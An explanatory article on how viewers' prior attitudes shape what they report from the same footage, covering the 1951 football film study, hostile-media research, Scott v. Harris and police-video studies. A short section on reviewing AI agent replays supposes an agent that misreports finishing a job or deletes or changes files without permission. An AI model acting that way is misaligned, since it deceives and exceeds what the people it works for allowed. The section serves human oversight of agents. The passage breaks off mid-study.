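# How prior attitudes change what people see in the same video

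## What it means for two people to see the same video differently

People who watch the same recording often give different accounts of it, and the differences tend to reflect their prior attitudes, meaning what they already felt or believed about the people, groups or machines shown. Psychologists have studied the effects of these attitudes since the early 1950s, first with film of a football game and later with news broadcasts, police video and recordings of protests. They have fairly well established that viewers with opposing attitudes report different things, but they still argue over whether these viewers see different things or see much the same things and judge them differently.

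### A football game on film

In November 1951, Dartmouth College played at Princeton University in the last American football game of the season for both teams. Princeton had won every game so far, and its star, Dick Kazmaier, had just appeared on the cover of *Time*. Kazmaier left the game with a broken nose in the second quarter, and a Dartmouth player left with a broken leg in the third. Officials penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, and Princeton won. For weeks afterwards, the campus newspapers argued over who had played dirty. Princeton's student paper mainly blamed Dartmouth, while Dartmouth's paper accused the Princeton coach of falsely claiming there was a plot against Kazmaier and then stirring up his players to take revenge.

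The psychologists Albert Hastorf, at Dartmouth, and Hadley Cantril, at Princeton, studied the quarrel in *They Saw a Game* (1954). They began with a questionnaire, which 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton undergraduates filled in a week after the game. Asked which team had started the rough play, 86 per cent of the Princeton students answered Dartmouth. Among the Dartmouth students, 36 per cent gave that answer and 53 per cent blamed both teams. The form offered "clean and fair" and "rough and dirty" as descriptions of the game, but 39 per cent of the Dartmouth students wrote in "rough and fair" instead.

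Those answers mixed what students had seen with what they had heard and read. So for the second step, Hastorf and Cantril showed the same film of the game to members of two Dartmouth fraternities in early December and members of two Princeton clubs in January. As they watched, the viewers marked on a form each rule violation they saw and whether it was "mild" or "flagrant". The average counts are below, with standard deviations (the typical spread around the average) in brackets.

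| Viewers | Infractions marked against Dartmouth | Infractions marked against Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 (2.7) | 4.4 (2.8) |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 (5.7) | 4.2 (3.5) |

The two groups agreed almost exactly on how many infractions Princeton committed. All of the polarization, meaning the gap between groups of viewers in what they report about the same footage, concerned Dartmouth. On average, Princeton students marked 5.5 more infractions against Dartmouth than Dartmouth students did, a large gap of about 1.2 pooled standard deviations. But the Princeton students also varied a good deal among themselves. One who was a standard deviation below his group's average marked about four infractions against Dartmouth, as many as the typical Dartmouth student.

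Princeton students marked about two flagrant infractions for every mild one by Dartmouth, and one flagrant for every three mild by their own team, as one would expect of loyal supporters. But the Dartmouth students also rated Dartmouth's infractions as more severe, marking about one flagrant for every mild one by Dartmouth and one flagrant for every two mild by Princeton. Loyalty may have led them to mark fewer Dartmouth fouls, but it did not lead them to see Princeton as the dirtier team.

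Hastorf and Cantril concluded from these figures that there was "no such 'thing' as a 'game' existing 'out there'" for people merely to observe. Far more happens on a football field than anyone experiences, they argued, and a happening becomes an event for a person only if it has some significance for him. It was therefore misleading to speak of different attitudes towards the same thing. Their favourite illustration was a telegram from a Dartmouth alumnus who had previewed the film, could not find the infractions he had heard so much about, and asked the college for the missing part. Rauner Library's *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), an article from Dartmouth's archive, identifies him as Norris Williamson, who was planning a showing for alumni in Denver. A college officer replied that the print was complete when it was sent. Cantril may have been less radical in the classroom. In Princeton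 Alumni Weekly's *Unforgettable game and lecture*, a former student recalled long afterwards that Cantril, lecturing two days after the game, spoke of three games: the one Princeton fans saw, the one Dartmouth fans saw, and the real one.

The counts don't fully support the published conclusion. Hastorf and Cantril reported totals for each team, not which plays the viewers marked, so a Dartmouth student who left a tackle unmarked may have missed it or may have seen it and thought it legal. Wühr, Fasold and Memmert (2020), in *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons*, favour the second explanation, because no objective standard exists for rough play. Dartmouth may also have committed more fouls, in which case the Princeton students may have been the better observers. The psychologists Boon and Davies addressed that problem in a later version of the study, *Extra-stimulus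 influences on eyewitness perception and recall* (1996). They showed English and Scottish students 25 excerpts from a soccer match between England and Scotland, chosen so that each side committed the same number of offences, and left out the referee's decisions. The students' rulings still favoured their own team.

### News that looks hostile to both sides

An experiment at Stanford University suggests that viewers do not always see what they would like to see. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper recruited 144 students a few weeks after the massacre of September 1982, in which Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Israel had moved its forces into West Beirut just before the massacre, and much of the American coverage dealt with Israel's share of the responsibility. Sixty-eight students called themselves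 generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They all watched the same six segments of network news, which ran for 36 minutes in total.

The pro-Israeli students gave the programmes an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), where 5 meant fair. Each group thought the broadcasters were biased against its own side. They also disagreed about the content. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 16 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 57 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Arab students estimated 42 and 26 per cent.

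A football supporter who overlooks his own team's fouls comes away with a picture he likes, but the Stanford students came away with one they disliked. The pro-Israeli group expected 68 per cent of neutral viewers to become more negative towards Israel, while the pro-Arab group expected only 37 per cent. Presumably each group would have preferred the other's forecast, and if so, wishful thinking cannot have directly caused either one. Another important difference is that the Dartmouth and Princeton viewers judged the people in their film, whereas the Stanford students judged the people who had made theirs.

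Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In the first, a partisan who is sure that nearly all the truth lies on one side finds a balanced report unfair, even if he agrees with his opponents about what it contains. In the second, partisans disagree about the contents themselves, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references showed. To separate the two, the researchers compared the groups' ratings of bias while statistically controlling for what each viewer thought the programmes had contained. The groups still differed, so differences in perceived content explained at most part of the gap, and the first mechanism also contributed.

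Within both partisan groups, the students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict highest saw the most bias against their side, so ignorance does not explain the result either. Students who felt more emotionally involved also saw more bias, but this link was consistently weaker. The effect may still require some strength of feeling. The same researchers had earlier shown specific press articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, when few of the participants cared much, and found no general tendency to see the coverage as hostile. It remains unclear who was right about the Beirut broadcasts. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but Vallone and colleagues warned against using them as a standard because the better-informed neutrals' ratings fell about midway between those of the two partisan groups.

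### From footage to answer

The students gave their estimates only after the 36 minutes were over, so a pro-Arab student who reported few attacks on Israel may have overlooked them, discounted them or forgotten them. A prior attitude could affect any of the steps between seeing the footage and answering a form. Suppose that one supporter of each team watches a recording of the whole play in which a tackle broke Kazmaier's nose. A Princeton magazine wrote at the time that the tackle came well after he had thrown the ball, while the Dartmouth paper treated such injuries as the normal risk of his position.

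- Where the eyes go. Once the ball leaves Kazmaier's hand, the Dartmouth supporter follows it downfield, while the Princeton supporter keeps watching Kazmaier. One of them never looks at the tackle.
- What the viewer notices. Both may look straight at the collision, yet only the Princeton supporter, who has been expecting an attack on Kazmaier, registers the delay between throw and hit.
- How the viewer interprets it. Both register the delay. One takes it as proof of intent, and the other sees a heavy man at full speed who could not stop.
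- What the viewer remembers. A week of reading the campus paper may stretch the delay in one memory and erase it from the other.
- What verdict the viewer gives. Two people can agree on every physical detail and still differ over whether a hit that late is flagrant, mild or no infraction at all.
- What the viewer chooses to say. The Dartmouth supporter may privately think the hit flagrant and mark it mild out of loyalty.

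Each of these possibilities can lead a viewer to mark the form in the same way. Hastorf and Cantril's viewers filled in their forms during the film, so they had little time to forget what they saw, but this does not distinguish between the other possibilities.

To tell a difference in perception from a difference in later judgment, researchers have to measure more than viewers' final answers. In *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception*, Huff, Papenmeier and colleagues (2017) studied 58 devoted fans of Borussia Dortmund or Bayern Munich who watched the 2013 Champions League final live in separate cubicles. Some of the fans pressed a button whenever one meaningful event seemed to end and another to begin. Their timing matched fellow fans' no better than rivals', and a small set of gaze recordings also showed no difference by team. In a memory test, the fans watched seven-second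 clips and said whether possession had changed in the match right after each clip. Neither group did better on clips of its own team in possession, although both felt more confident about them. The clear difference came ten to twelve days later, when Bayern fans credited Bayern with a larger contribution to the match than Dortmund fans did.

That pattern suggests that prior attitudes affect the later steps, especially the verdict. But the memory test didn't cover the kind of judgment disputed in 1951. Fans have little reason to misremember who had the ball, and nobody in the test had to decide whether a tackle was late or malicious. Brain scans of nine Chelsea and nine Manchester United supporters also point to the later steps, though the sample is small. In *Neural Correlates of Group Bias During Natural Viewing*, Andrews, Smith and colleagues found that activity in the visual parts of the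 brain rose and fell in step across viewers, whichever club they supported. Fans of the same club resembled one another more closely only in frontal and deeper regions, which the researchers associate with evaluating what has already been seen.

### Where the attitude comes from, and how researchers can tell

A prior attitude can have at least three sources. One is group loyalty, as when a student supports the college team. Another is an opinion of the person being watched. Someone with no tie to either college might still have admired Kazmaier or thought him overpraised. A third is information the viewer receives beforehand, such as a newspaper report that one team set out to injure an opponent. In 1951, a Princeton student could be influenced by all three, since he was loyal to Princeton, probably admired its star, and had been reading Princeton's account of the game for weeks before he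 saw the film. He had also heard a different accusation from the one circulating at Dartmouth. Asked on the questionnaire what the charges were, 35 per cent of Princeton students mentioned unnecessary roughness, against 8 per cent at Dartmouth, where far more students thought the complaint was that Kazmaier had been deliberately targeted.

Loyalty to a college is a measured prior, an attitude that viewers already hold and researchers only record. People who differ in one attitude usually differ in other ways, and any of these may explain the result. Among the Stanford students, knowledge of the Middle East and emotional involvement in it were so closely linked that Vallone and colleagues could not cleanly separate the two. The best-known modern survey of this kind, on the police chase tape in the US Supreme Court case *Scott v. Harris*, has the same problem.

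An assigned prior is a belief or loyalty that researchers assign at random. Because random assignment balances other differences between the groups, apart from sampling error, researchers can attribute a gap in the groups' reports to the prior they assigned. In *Seeing is believing*, Molenberghs, Halász and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned male volunteers to a red or a blue team, gave them jackets to match, and had them compete for about five minutes against supposed members of the other team. The volunteers then watched pairs of short clips, one from each team, of a hand reaching for a button, and said which reach was faster. Both teams saw identical clips. On average, the 24 men in the main test judged their own team's reach to be about 30 milliseconds faster than an identical reach by the other team.

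Five minutes on a meaningless team was therefore enough to bias people's judgement of speed. The bias was slight and disappeared when the two reaches differed by 200 milliseconds, which suggests that an attitude of this strength matters mainly in close calls. A second group of 24 did a similar task in a brain scanner and chose their own team in 54 per cent of the evenly matched pairs. Molenberghs and colleagues concluded from the scans that the bias arises in perception rather than in the decision, which seems to conflict with what Andrews and colleagues found in football supporters.

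Assigning people a prior attitude shows that the attitude has an effect, but not what kind of thinking produces it. One possibility is motivated reasoning, in which people handle evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) explains that people can do this only as far as they can construct reasonable-looking justifications for the conclusion. A Dartmouth supporter can persuade himself that a hit was accidental and caused by momentum, but he would struggle to believe that Kazmaier's nose was not broken.

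Confirmation bias is seeking or crediting evidence that fits what one already expects, whether or not one wants it to be true. In a 1979 experiment described by Vallone and colleagues, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which had mixed results, on whether it deters crime. Each side accepted the findings that supported its view at face value and criticized the others, and the two sides ended further apart than they began. Partisans usually expect what they want, so either expectation or desire could explain a result like this. The two differ in a pessimistic supporter who is sure his own team will play dirty and notices every foul it commits. They may also differ in the Beirut study, where Vallone and colleagues attribute the perception of hostile coverage partly to confirmation bias, even though the viewers disliked what they saw.

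Naive realism is the belief that one sees events as they are, so anyone who disagrees must be biased or uninformed. It concerns how viewers explain a disagreement. Lee Ross, one of the Stanford researchers, told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it white, both will call a third person biased for saying it is grey. The Dartmouth alumnus with the telegram reasoned similarly when he inferred that somebody had cut the film because it did not match the reports. Boon and Davies found some of the same confidence in their students, who did not realise they had favoured their own side and gave reasons that made their rulings look sound. Viewers this confident have no obvious reason to watch the clip again.

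### Replays of AI agents

The same questions arise when the video shows an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking, typing or running code. A replay is a screen recording, or a sequence of screenshots, of what the agent did on a computer. It may come with a trace, the written log of the agent's steps, its tool calls (requests to other programs) and its stated reasons.

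People review replays because an agent's report that it finished a job is weak evidence that it did the job properly. Someone who asked an agent to reconcile a month of invoices may want to know whether it opened all of them, where a wrong total came from, or whether it changed a file without permission. A manager may also watch a few replays before deciding whether to let the agent work with less supervision.

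A reviewer can bring prior attitudes to this work from the same three sources: loyalty to the team that built the agent, an opinion formed on earlier jobs, or a colleague's warning that it failed last week. Replays also contain moments as open to interpretation as a late tackle. For example, the agent might move forty files to the bin halfway through the invoices. A reviewer who trusts the agent may think it is removing duplicates, while one who distrusts it may think it is losing records. The reviewer may be able to settle the question by checking the bin, whereas the students who watched the 1951 film had no way to settle their dispute.

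## The police chase tape in Scott v. Harris

In 2007, the US Supreme Court decided Scott v. Harris largely on what eight of its nine Justices saw in a police video, though the ninth watched the same video and disagreed. Three law professors then showed it to about 1,350 Americans to find out who would agree with the majority and who would agree with the dissenter.

### The chase and the ruling

Just before 11 p.m. on 29 March 2001, police outside Atlanta, Georgia, clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. When an officer switched on his flashing lights, Harris sped away. Timothy Scott, a county deputy, joined the pursuit without knowing why it had begun. Harris turned into the car park of a closed shopping centre, where police cars nearly boxed him in, but he struck Scott's car and got back on the road. About six minutes and nearly ten miles after the chase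 began, Scott deliberately rammed the back of Harris's car. The car ran down an embankment and overturned, leaving Harris paralysed from the neck down.

Harris sued, arguing that Scott had used excessive force in violation of the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. Scott asked for summary judgment, in which a judge ends a case before trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Judges deciding such a request normally have to accept the other party's version of events, and two lower courts did so and refused Scott's request. In Harris's version, the roads were mostly empty, and he slowed for turns, usually signalled and never lost control.

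The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *Scott v. Harris* (2007). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a court should not adopt a story "blatantly contradicted by the record, so that no reasonable jury could believe it". The record included video from the pursuing police cars. Scalia saw Harris race down narrow roads, swerve around more than a dozen cars and force other drivers onto the shoulder, and he compared the pursuit to a frightening Hollywood car chase. The Court put the tape on its website and said it was happy to let it "speak for itself".

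Justice John Paul Stevens thought the tape confirmed what the lower courts had said. By his count, Harris crossed into the opposite lane no more than five times, always to overtake, usually with his indicator on and never with a car coming towards him. Stevens, who was 87, suggested that his younger colleagues would have reacted more calmly if they had learned to drive when most fast driving was on two-lane roads.

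The two Justices agreed about much of what the video showed and disagreed mostly about how to interpret and judge Harris's driving. Both saw cars at the side of the road, but Scalia thought Harris had forced them there, while Stevens thought the drivers had pulled over because they heard the sirens, as they would for an ambulance. Scalia accepted that the road was clear when Scott rammed Harris's car. The traffic lights were the closest they came to disagreeing about something visible. Scalia saw Harris run several red lights, whereas Stevens said the cameras were too far behind to show clearly what colour the lights were when Harris reached them.

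The video changed the mind of at least one member of the majority. Justice Stephen Breyer told Harris's lawyer in court that he had sided with Harris after reading the appeals court's opinion, but then he watched the tape. A recording can evidently overturn a first impression, although Breyer's came from reading a legal opinion and may not have been deeply held.

### Showing the tape to the public

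Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, studied how ordinary Americans saw the tape, which the Court had invited the public to watch. In the autumn of 2007 they showed it to about 1,350 adults drawn at random from an online panel of some 40,000 Americans and asked them to imagine that they were jurors.

Before watching the tape, the participants read a list of facts that neither side disputed, including Harris's speed and the length of the chase. They learned that the police had checked his number plate and knew that nobody had reported the car stolen. They also learned that Scott knew ramming the car could kill Harris, and that the crash had paralysed Harris.

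They then watched a six-minute colour video with sound. Two police cars had filmed the chase and swapped places halfway through, so the researchers joined the two recordings to keep the viewer in the car directly behind Harris. Shortly before the impact, viewers could hear the dispatcher give the instruction to "take him out". After the video, the participants gave their opinions on five points:

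- whether Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death
- whether it put the police at serious risk of death
- whether the chase was not worth the danger to the public, so that the police should have tried to arrest him later
- whether Harris or the police were more at fault for the risk to the public
- whether the danger Harris posed justified ending the chase in a way that endangered his life

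Respondents rated fault from 1 (police much more at fault) to 5 (Harris much more at fault), and rated their agreement with the other four items from 1 to 6.

Kahan and colleagues also knew each person's race, sex, age, income, education, region, party and political ideology. In a separate survey several weeks earlier, they had measured two "cultural worldviews". One scale ran from hierarchical to egalitarian. Hierarchical people tended to agree, for example, that many social problems come from the decline of families in which the man works and the woman stays home, while egalitarian people wanted to reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex. The other ran from individualists, who think people should look after themselves, to communitarians, who think society should make sure everyone's basic needs are met. The researchers predicted that hierarchical individualists would resent a driver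 who defied the police, and egalitarian communitarians would resent the police for abusing their power.

### How far the groups differed

Most participants agreed with the Court. About 75 per cent thought the danger justified deadly force, and 74 per cent blamed Harris more than the police. They were more evenly divided over whether the chase was worth the risk, with 45 per cent saying it was not. The average answers of several groups are below.

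| Viewers | Harris endangered the public (1–6) | Chase not worth the risk (1–6) | Fault (1 = police, 5 = Harris) | Deadly force justified (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.42 | 3.87 | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| White | 5.03 | 3.04 | 4.32 | 4.55 |
| Democratic | 4.85 | 3.55 | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Republican | 5.14 | 2.70 | 4.51 | 4.82 |
| Egalitarian | 4.90 | 3.52 | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| Hierarchical | 5.05 | 2.84 | 4.40 | 4.73 |

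The midpoint of a six-point scale is 3.5, so Black viewers were on average almost exactly undecided about whether Scott was justified. On average, every other group in the table leaned towards the Court's view that the use of force was justified, though Democrats and egalitarians did so less firmly than Republicans and hierarchical viewers.

Each pair of groups differed least on the danger to the public, the item in the table closest to a description of the driving. Egalitarian and hierarchical viewers differed by only 0.15 points on it, compared with 0.59 on whether force was justified. But the danger to the police fits this pattern less well, since Black and white viewers differed by 0.86 points on it, slightly more than on whether the chase was worthwhile.

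The results did not support Stevens's theory about age. Viewers over 53 and viewers under 37 rated Harris about equally dangerous to the public, with averages of 4.84 and 4.89, although the older group was more likely to think the police shouldn't have chased him.

Many of these characteristics go together, so Kahan and colleagues also ran a regression for each question to estimate how strongly each characteristic was linked to the answers when the others were held constant. Being Black rather than white had the largest effect across the questions. Having a hierarchical rather than egalitarian worldview also had a fairly large effect on every question except the one about danger to the public. Sex and the individualist scale had no clear effect of their own.

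### Ron, Linda, Bernie and Pat

A regression separates the effects of characteristics that often occur together in real life. To show their possible combined effect, Kahan and colleagues invented four jurors and used the regression models to predict how people like them would answer. They ran each prediction many times, varying the estimates within their margins of error.

Ron is a wealthy white businessman from Arizona, extremely conservative and in the top quarter of the population for both hierarchy and individualism. Linda is a Black woman on a modest salary in Pennsylvania, a liberal Democrat in the top quarter for egalitarian and communitarian views. Bernie is a white professor in Vermont with politics like Linda's and even more egalitarian views. Pat is average in every respect, including race and sex. The table gives the predicted percentage of people like each of them who would agree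 at least slightly with each statement.

| Profile | Harris endangered the public | Chase not worth the risk | Harris more at fault than the police | Deadly force justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 93 | 24 | 94 | 87 |
| Pat | 88 | 44 | 79 | 78 |
| Bernie | 75 | 73 | 47 | 42 |
| Linda | 67 | 77 | 29 | 36 |

These gaps look much larger than the differences between the group averages, mainly because the profiles combine many characteristics that shift answers in the same direction. In the model for whether force was justified, being Black rather than white multiplies the odds of a more approving answer by about 0.52, and living in the Northeast rather than the West multiplies them by about 0.72. A Black Northeasterner therefore has about 0.37 times the odds of an otherwise identical white Westerner. Most of the other differences between Linda and Ron, such as income and worldview, widen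 the gap further.

The survey's egalitarian group was far more mixed than this. It included everyone on the egalitarian side of the median, including people barely past it and people otherwise much like Ron. Their answers partly cancelled out Linda's and Bernie's.

The profiles show what the models imply about people at the extremes, but they are predictions, not averages of real people's answers. Only about 6 per cent of the sample, or roughly 80 people, were Black, and few of them can have shared all of Linda's other characteristics. Her predicted answers therefore depend on the assumption that each characteristic has the same effect regardless of the others. Some of the detailed predictions for her and Ron also have margins of error of 11 or 12 percentage points.

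### What the survey can and cannot establish

Even with all the characteristics included, the regression models explained only about 4 to 14 per cent of the variation in people's answers. They explained the most on who was at fault and the least on the two questions about danger. Some of the remaining variation is presumably noise, since each answer was a single mark on a short scale. Still, guesses based on a viewer's race, party, income and worldview would often have been wrong.

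It is also unclear why the groups differed. Kahan and colleagues drew on three theories. One is that people judge the facts of an incident in a way that lets them blame whoever they already disapprove of. Another is that they protect their standing in a group by believing what the group believes, and the third is that they think behaviour they find shameful is also dangerous. All three are forms of motivated reasoning, and each would produce differences like those in the survey.

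Ordinary experience could also explain why viewers disagreed about the tape. Kahan and colleagues expected Black viewers to side with Harris partly because they were more likely to have had bad encounters with the police, or to know people who had. A viewer with that history might doubt that the police needed to ram the car without wanting to reach any particular conclusion, and that doubt need not be irrational. The survey did not directly ask people what they thought of the police or what had happened to them, so it cannot distinguish the effect of experience from the effect of wanting a particular conclusion. The study also measured viewers' worldview and race but could not randomly assign them. Kahan later partly addressed this limitation in an experiment that varied what he told viewers about a protest.

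Another problem is that the survey had no comparison group that read the agreed facts and answered the same questions without watching the tape. Someone who read only those facts could easily have formed a view about whether the police should chase a speeding driver whose number plate they already had. The groups might have differed just as much without the video, in which case their disagreement had little to do with what they saw. The video may even have brought them closer together, as it brought Breyer closer to Scalia.

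It is hard to conclude from the survey by Kahan and colleagues that people saw different things. The survey didn't ask how many cars Harris passed, whether he signalled, or whether the other drivers had pulled over before he reached them, although Stevens and Scalia argued about these details. It did ask whether the chase was "worth" the danger, which is a judgment about values as well as risks. Even when asked about a "great risk of death," two people could imagine the same odds of a crash and disagree about whether to call them great. The researchers had a good reason to ask these questions, since the Court had relied on all of these judgments, but their survey is much better evidence of disagreement over verdicts than over what was on the tape.

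The study also does not predict what a real jury would have decided, as Kahan and colleagues pointed out. Jurors would have heard other evidence and argued with one another before voting. Knowing about the crash may have made the driving look more dangerous, but every viewer knew about it, so hindsight cannot easily explain the differences between groups.

### The argument about cognitive illiberalism

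Kahan and colleagues did not claim that Scott should have lost. They objected to the majority's reasoning, which they thought was an example of "cognitive illiberalism". By this they meant a failure to recognise that people's perceptions of danger are connected to their views, which others may reject, of what a good society looks like. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who disagree with the Court about the tape have values and experiences in common, so they are not just random outliers.
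2. People tend to form beliefs about facts that suit the values of their group, usually without realising it. This applies to those who agree with the Court as well as to those who disagree.
3. They are good at noticing this influence in their opponents and bad at noticing it in themselves, which is a form of naive realism.
4. Judges who find the facts obvious are therefore likely to think that anyone who sees them differently is biased or unreasonable.
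5. Juries are not there only to get the facts right. They also help people accept a verdict they dislike, because they know that someone with their outlook could take part in the discussion.
6. When a court says that no reasonable juror could hold a view that is common in a particular group, it shuts that group out of the discussion and gives its members less reason to accept the law as their own.

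As a remedy, they suggested that a judge about to grant summary judgment should try to picture the jurors who would disagree. If the judge can imagine only a few odd individuals, the judge can grant it. If the dissenters belong to a recognisable group, the judge should consider sending the case to a jury or deciding it for a different reason. In Scott's case, the Court could have said that constitutional rules need to be uniform, that letting reckless drivers escape would encourage more reckless driving, or that voters can be trusted to restrain police chases. Kahan had represented a group of state and local governments that made the last of these arguments to the Court, and the three authors did not agree on the merits of every alternative.

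The survey mainly supports the claim that dissenters have something in common, and that support is limited because the characteristics it measured predicted people's answers only weakly. The claims about unconscious motives and about judges rest on other research. The votes in this case do not fit the claim about judges especially well, because Breyer, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and David Souter, who usually sided with the Court's liberals, all joined Scalia's opinion. Perhaps what Justices have in common as lawyers outweighs their politics, but the survey did not compare judges with anyone else.

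The point about juries does not really depend on the psychology. If a quarter of the public thinks Scott's use of force was unjustified, a court that calls their view unreasonable owes them an explanation, whether their disagreement comes from motivated reasoning or from experience. But a recognisable group can be wrong about a plain fact. Kahan and colleagues accepted that judges can often rely on video, for example when it shows that a man suing a shop tripped over his own shoelace. Yet under their test a judge considers who would disagree, not directly whether the recording settles the matter. A judge who followed it strictly might hesitate to reject a false claim because a particular group was inclined to believe it.

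The U.S. Supreme Court majority's opinion also contains a legal objection to using the survey in this way. For Scalia, the factual issue was whether Harris's driving endangered human life. Once the tape had settled that, whether Scott acted reasonably was a question of law for judges. On this view, the jury would never have decided whether force was justified, and the survey's most striking disagreements were about matters that the jury would not have decided. Even among people like Linda, the models predicted that two in three would agree that Harris put the public at great risk of death. But the other third is a large group if no reasonable juror could disagree. Kahan and colleagues asked about the whole question because Breyer and Ginsburg had treated all of it as dependent on the facts of each case.

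Legal scholars began arguing about the tape before the survey came out. Two days after the Court heard the case, the law professor Orin Kerr wrote that Breyer should believe his own eyes. Kerr (2007) disclosed in *Summary of the Opinions in Scott v. Harris* that he had been one of Scott's lawyers. Jessica Silbey, another legal scholar, responded to the ruling in the Baltimore Sun, writing that every film has a point of view. This tape shows the police's point of view, since viewers see the whole chase from a pursuing patrol car.

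Responses to the survey were partly favourable. Tushnet (2008), in *Recent reading*, valued its challenge to the usual division between facts and values, because false advertising law constantly moves between the two while purportedly dealing only in facts. On the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog to which Kerr contributed, *"Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe," And Whose Version of the Fourth Amendment?* called the idea behind the study "great" and summarised the study as concluding that Scalia had privileged "a conservative white male view of the case". That summary overstates the results, since women, Democrats and liberals also leaned towards thinking the force was justified, averaging between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 6.

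### How courts have used the ruling

*Scott v. Harris* set one rule about car chases and another about evidence. Under the first, police who use force to end a chase that endangers bystanders do not violate the Fourth Amendment, even if they put the driver at risk of death. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014) that officers who shot at a fleeing driver had not violated the Fourth Amendment.

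The rule about evidence is broader because it can apply to any recording that conflicts with someone's story, but it does not allow a judge to ignore everything that person says. Scalia noted that nobody claimed the tape had been altered or that it misrepresented the chase. He rejected the parts of Harris's account that he thought the tape disproved, but said the Court still had to draw inferences in Harris's favour as far as the record would support them.

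Lower courts soon used video in similar ways, and Kahan and colleagues cited two decisions from the summer of 2007 that had different results. In *Sharp v. Fisher*, a federal court in Georgia relied on a police video to grant summary judgment and, like the Supreme Court, put the video on its website. In *Green v. New Jersey State Police*, a federal appeals court used video to establish some of the facts but upheld a lower court's refusal to grant summary judgment.

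The rule is easiest to apply when a person denies something specific that a camera would have captured. If Harris had sworn that he never crossed the centre line, a judge could have checked the tape and found that he did. His claim that he was little threat to anyone is harder to check, because it depends on what the other drivers were doing, why they had pulled over, and how much risk a person thinks is acceptable.

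## Attitudes to police, and whether video weakens them more than written accounts do

The chase-tape survey did not measure viewers' attitudes to the police, and it had no group that answered the questions without seeing the tape. Sommers (2016), in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, reported two studies that help fill these gaps. The first measured how viewers felt about the police, and the second compared a video of an arrest with written accounts of it.

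After a police officer shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, many Americans hoped that cameras would end disputes about police violence. Three months after the shooting, 71 per cent of white respondents to a local poll believed that the officer had been seriously injured before he fired, compared with 9 per cent of Black respondents. Commentators lamented that no camera had recorded the shooting, and President Obama proposed buying 50,000 body cameras for police.

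### Three arrests on film

For her first study, Sommers used survey data that other researchers had collected from 1,361 people in fifteen American cities. Participants rated seven statements about their local police, including whether they generally liked the officers and whether the officers would respect their values. Sommers averaged the ratings into an identification score, measuring how far people felt the police were like them and shared their values.

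The participants also watched three clips filmed from police cars. After each clip, they answered questions about facts (such as whether the officer displayed a weapon), fairness (such as whether he treated the citizen with respect) and his overall conduct (such as whether he deserved punishment). Sommers scored the answers from 1 to 7, with higher numbers favouring the police. The table shows how much the average score rose with each extra point of identification, also measured from 1 to 7.

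| Clip | Facts | Fairness | Overall conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude man: a white man refuses instructions and a white officer restrains him | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Aggressive man: a Black man starts a scuffle with two white officers, who use force | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Confused man: a white officer questions a polite, disoriented Black man and leads him away in handcuffs | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

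All nine effects were statistically significant. Two people at opposite ends of the identification scale would differ by between 0.5 and 0.8 points on the facts, and by between 1.1 and 1.9 points on the officer's conduct. As with the chase tape, viewers disagreed less about what happened than about how to judge it. Identification was a weak guide to any one person's answers because, on its own, it accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in factual scores and 3 to 7 per cent of the variation in overall judgments.

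Once Sommers took identification into account, a viewer's race made a clear difference in only three of the nine comparisons, all involving the clips of Black men. Part of the large effect of race in the chase-tape survey may therefore have come from attitudes to police.

The most surprising result concerned questions with little room for interpretation, such as whether the officer displayed or used a weapon. In an appendix, Sommers reported how identification with the police correlated with each answer. People who identified more with the police were firmer in saying that the officer had not used or shown a weapon to the rude man (0.11) or the confused man (0.16), but the correlation was only 0.02 for the aggressive man. The correlation was negative (−0.16) for whether the officers used physical force against the aggressive man, meaning that people who identified more with the police were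 more willing to say that the officers had. Perhaps they thought the force was justified and saw no reason to deny it.

These details also allow an explanation other than bias. On 16 of the 18 factual items, people who identified more with the police tended to give a more emphatic version of the average answer. For example, most viewers thought the confused man had complied, and people who identified strongly with the police were slightly surer of it, although this answer hardly favours the officer who handcuffed him. They may have watched more carefully, or they may tend to choose the ends of rating scales, including when they rate their local police. Because the average answer usually favoured the police, either habit would look like a bias towards them. Sommers measured which side people's answers favoured, not whether the answers were correct, so her first study can't rule out either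 possibility.

### Video against written accounts

In the summer of 2009, a deputy in Livingston, Louisiana, choked a motorist named Donel Stogner to death while arresting him. A camera in the police car recorded the struggle. For her second study, Sommers recruited 246 people online, measured their identification with the police, and gave each of them one of four kinds of evidence:

- a 49-second clip in which the deputy slams Stogner's head against the car and puts him in a chokehold
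- two opposed accounts, one from Stogner's point of view and one from the deputy's
- a neutral account, written by someone who had watched the clip without knowing the purpose of the study
- the deputy's account alone

The clip ends while Stogner is still struggling, and Sommers told nobody that he died.

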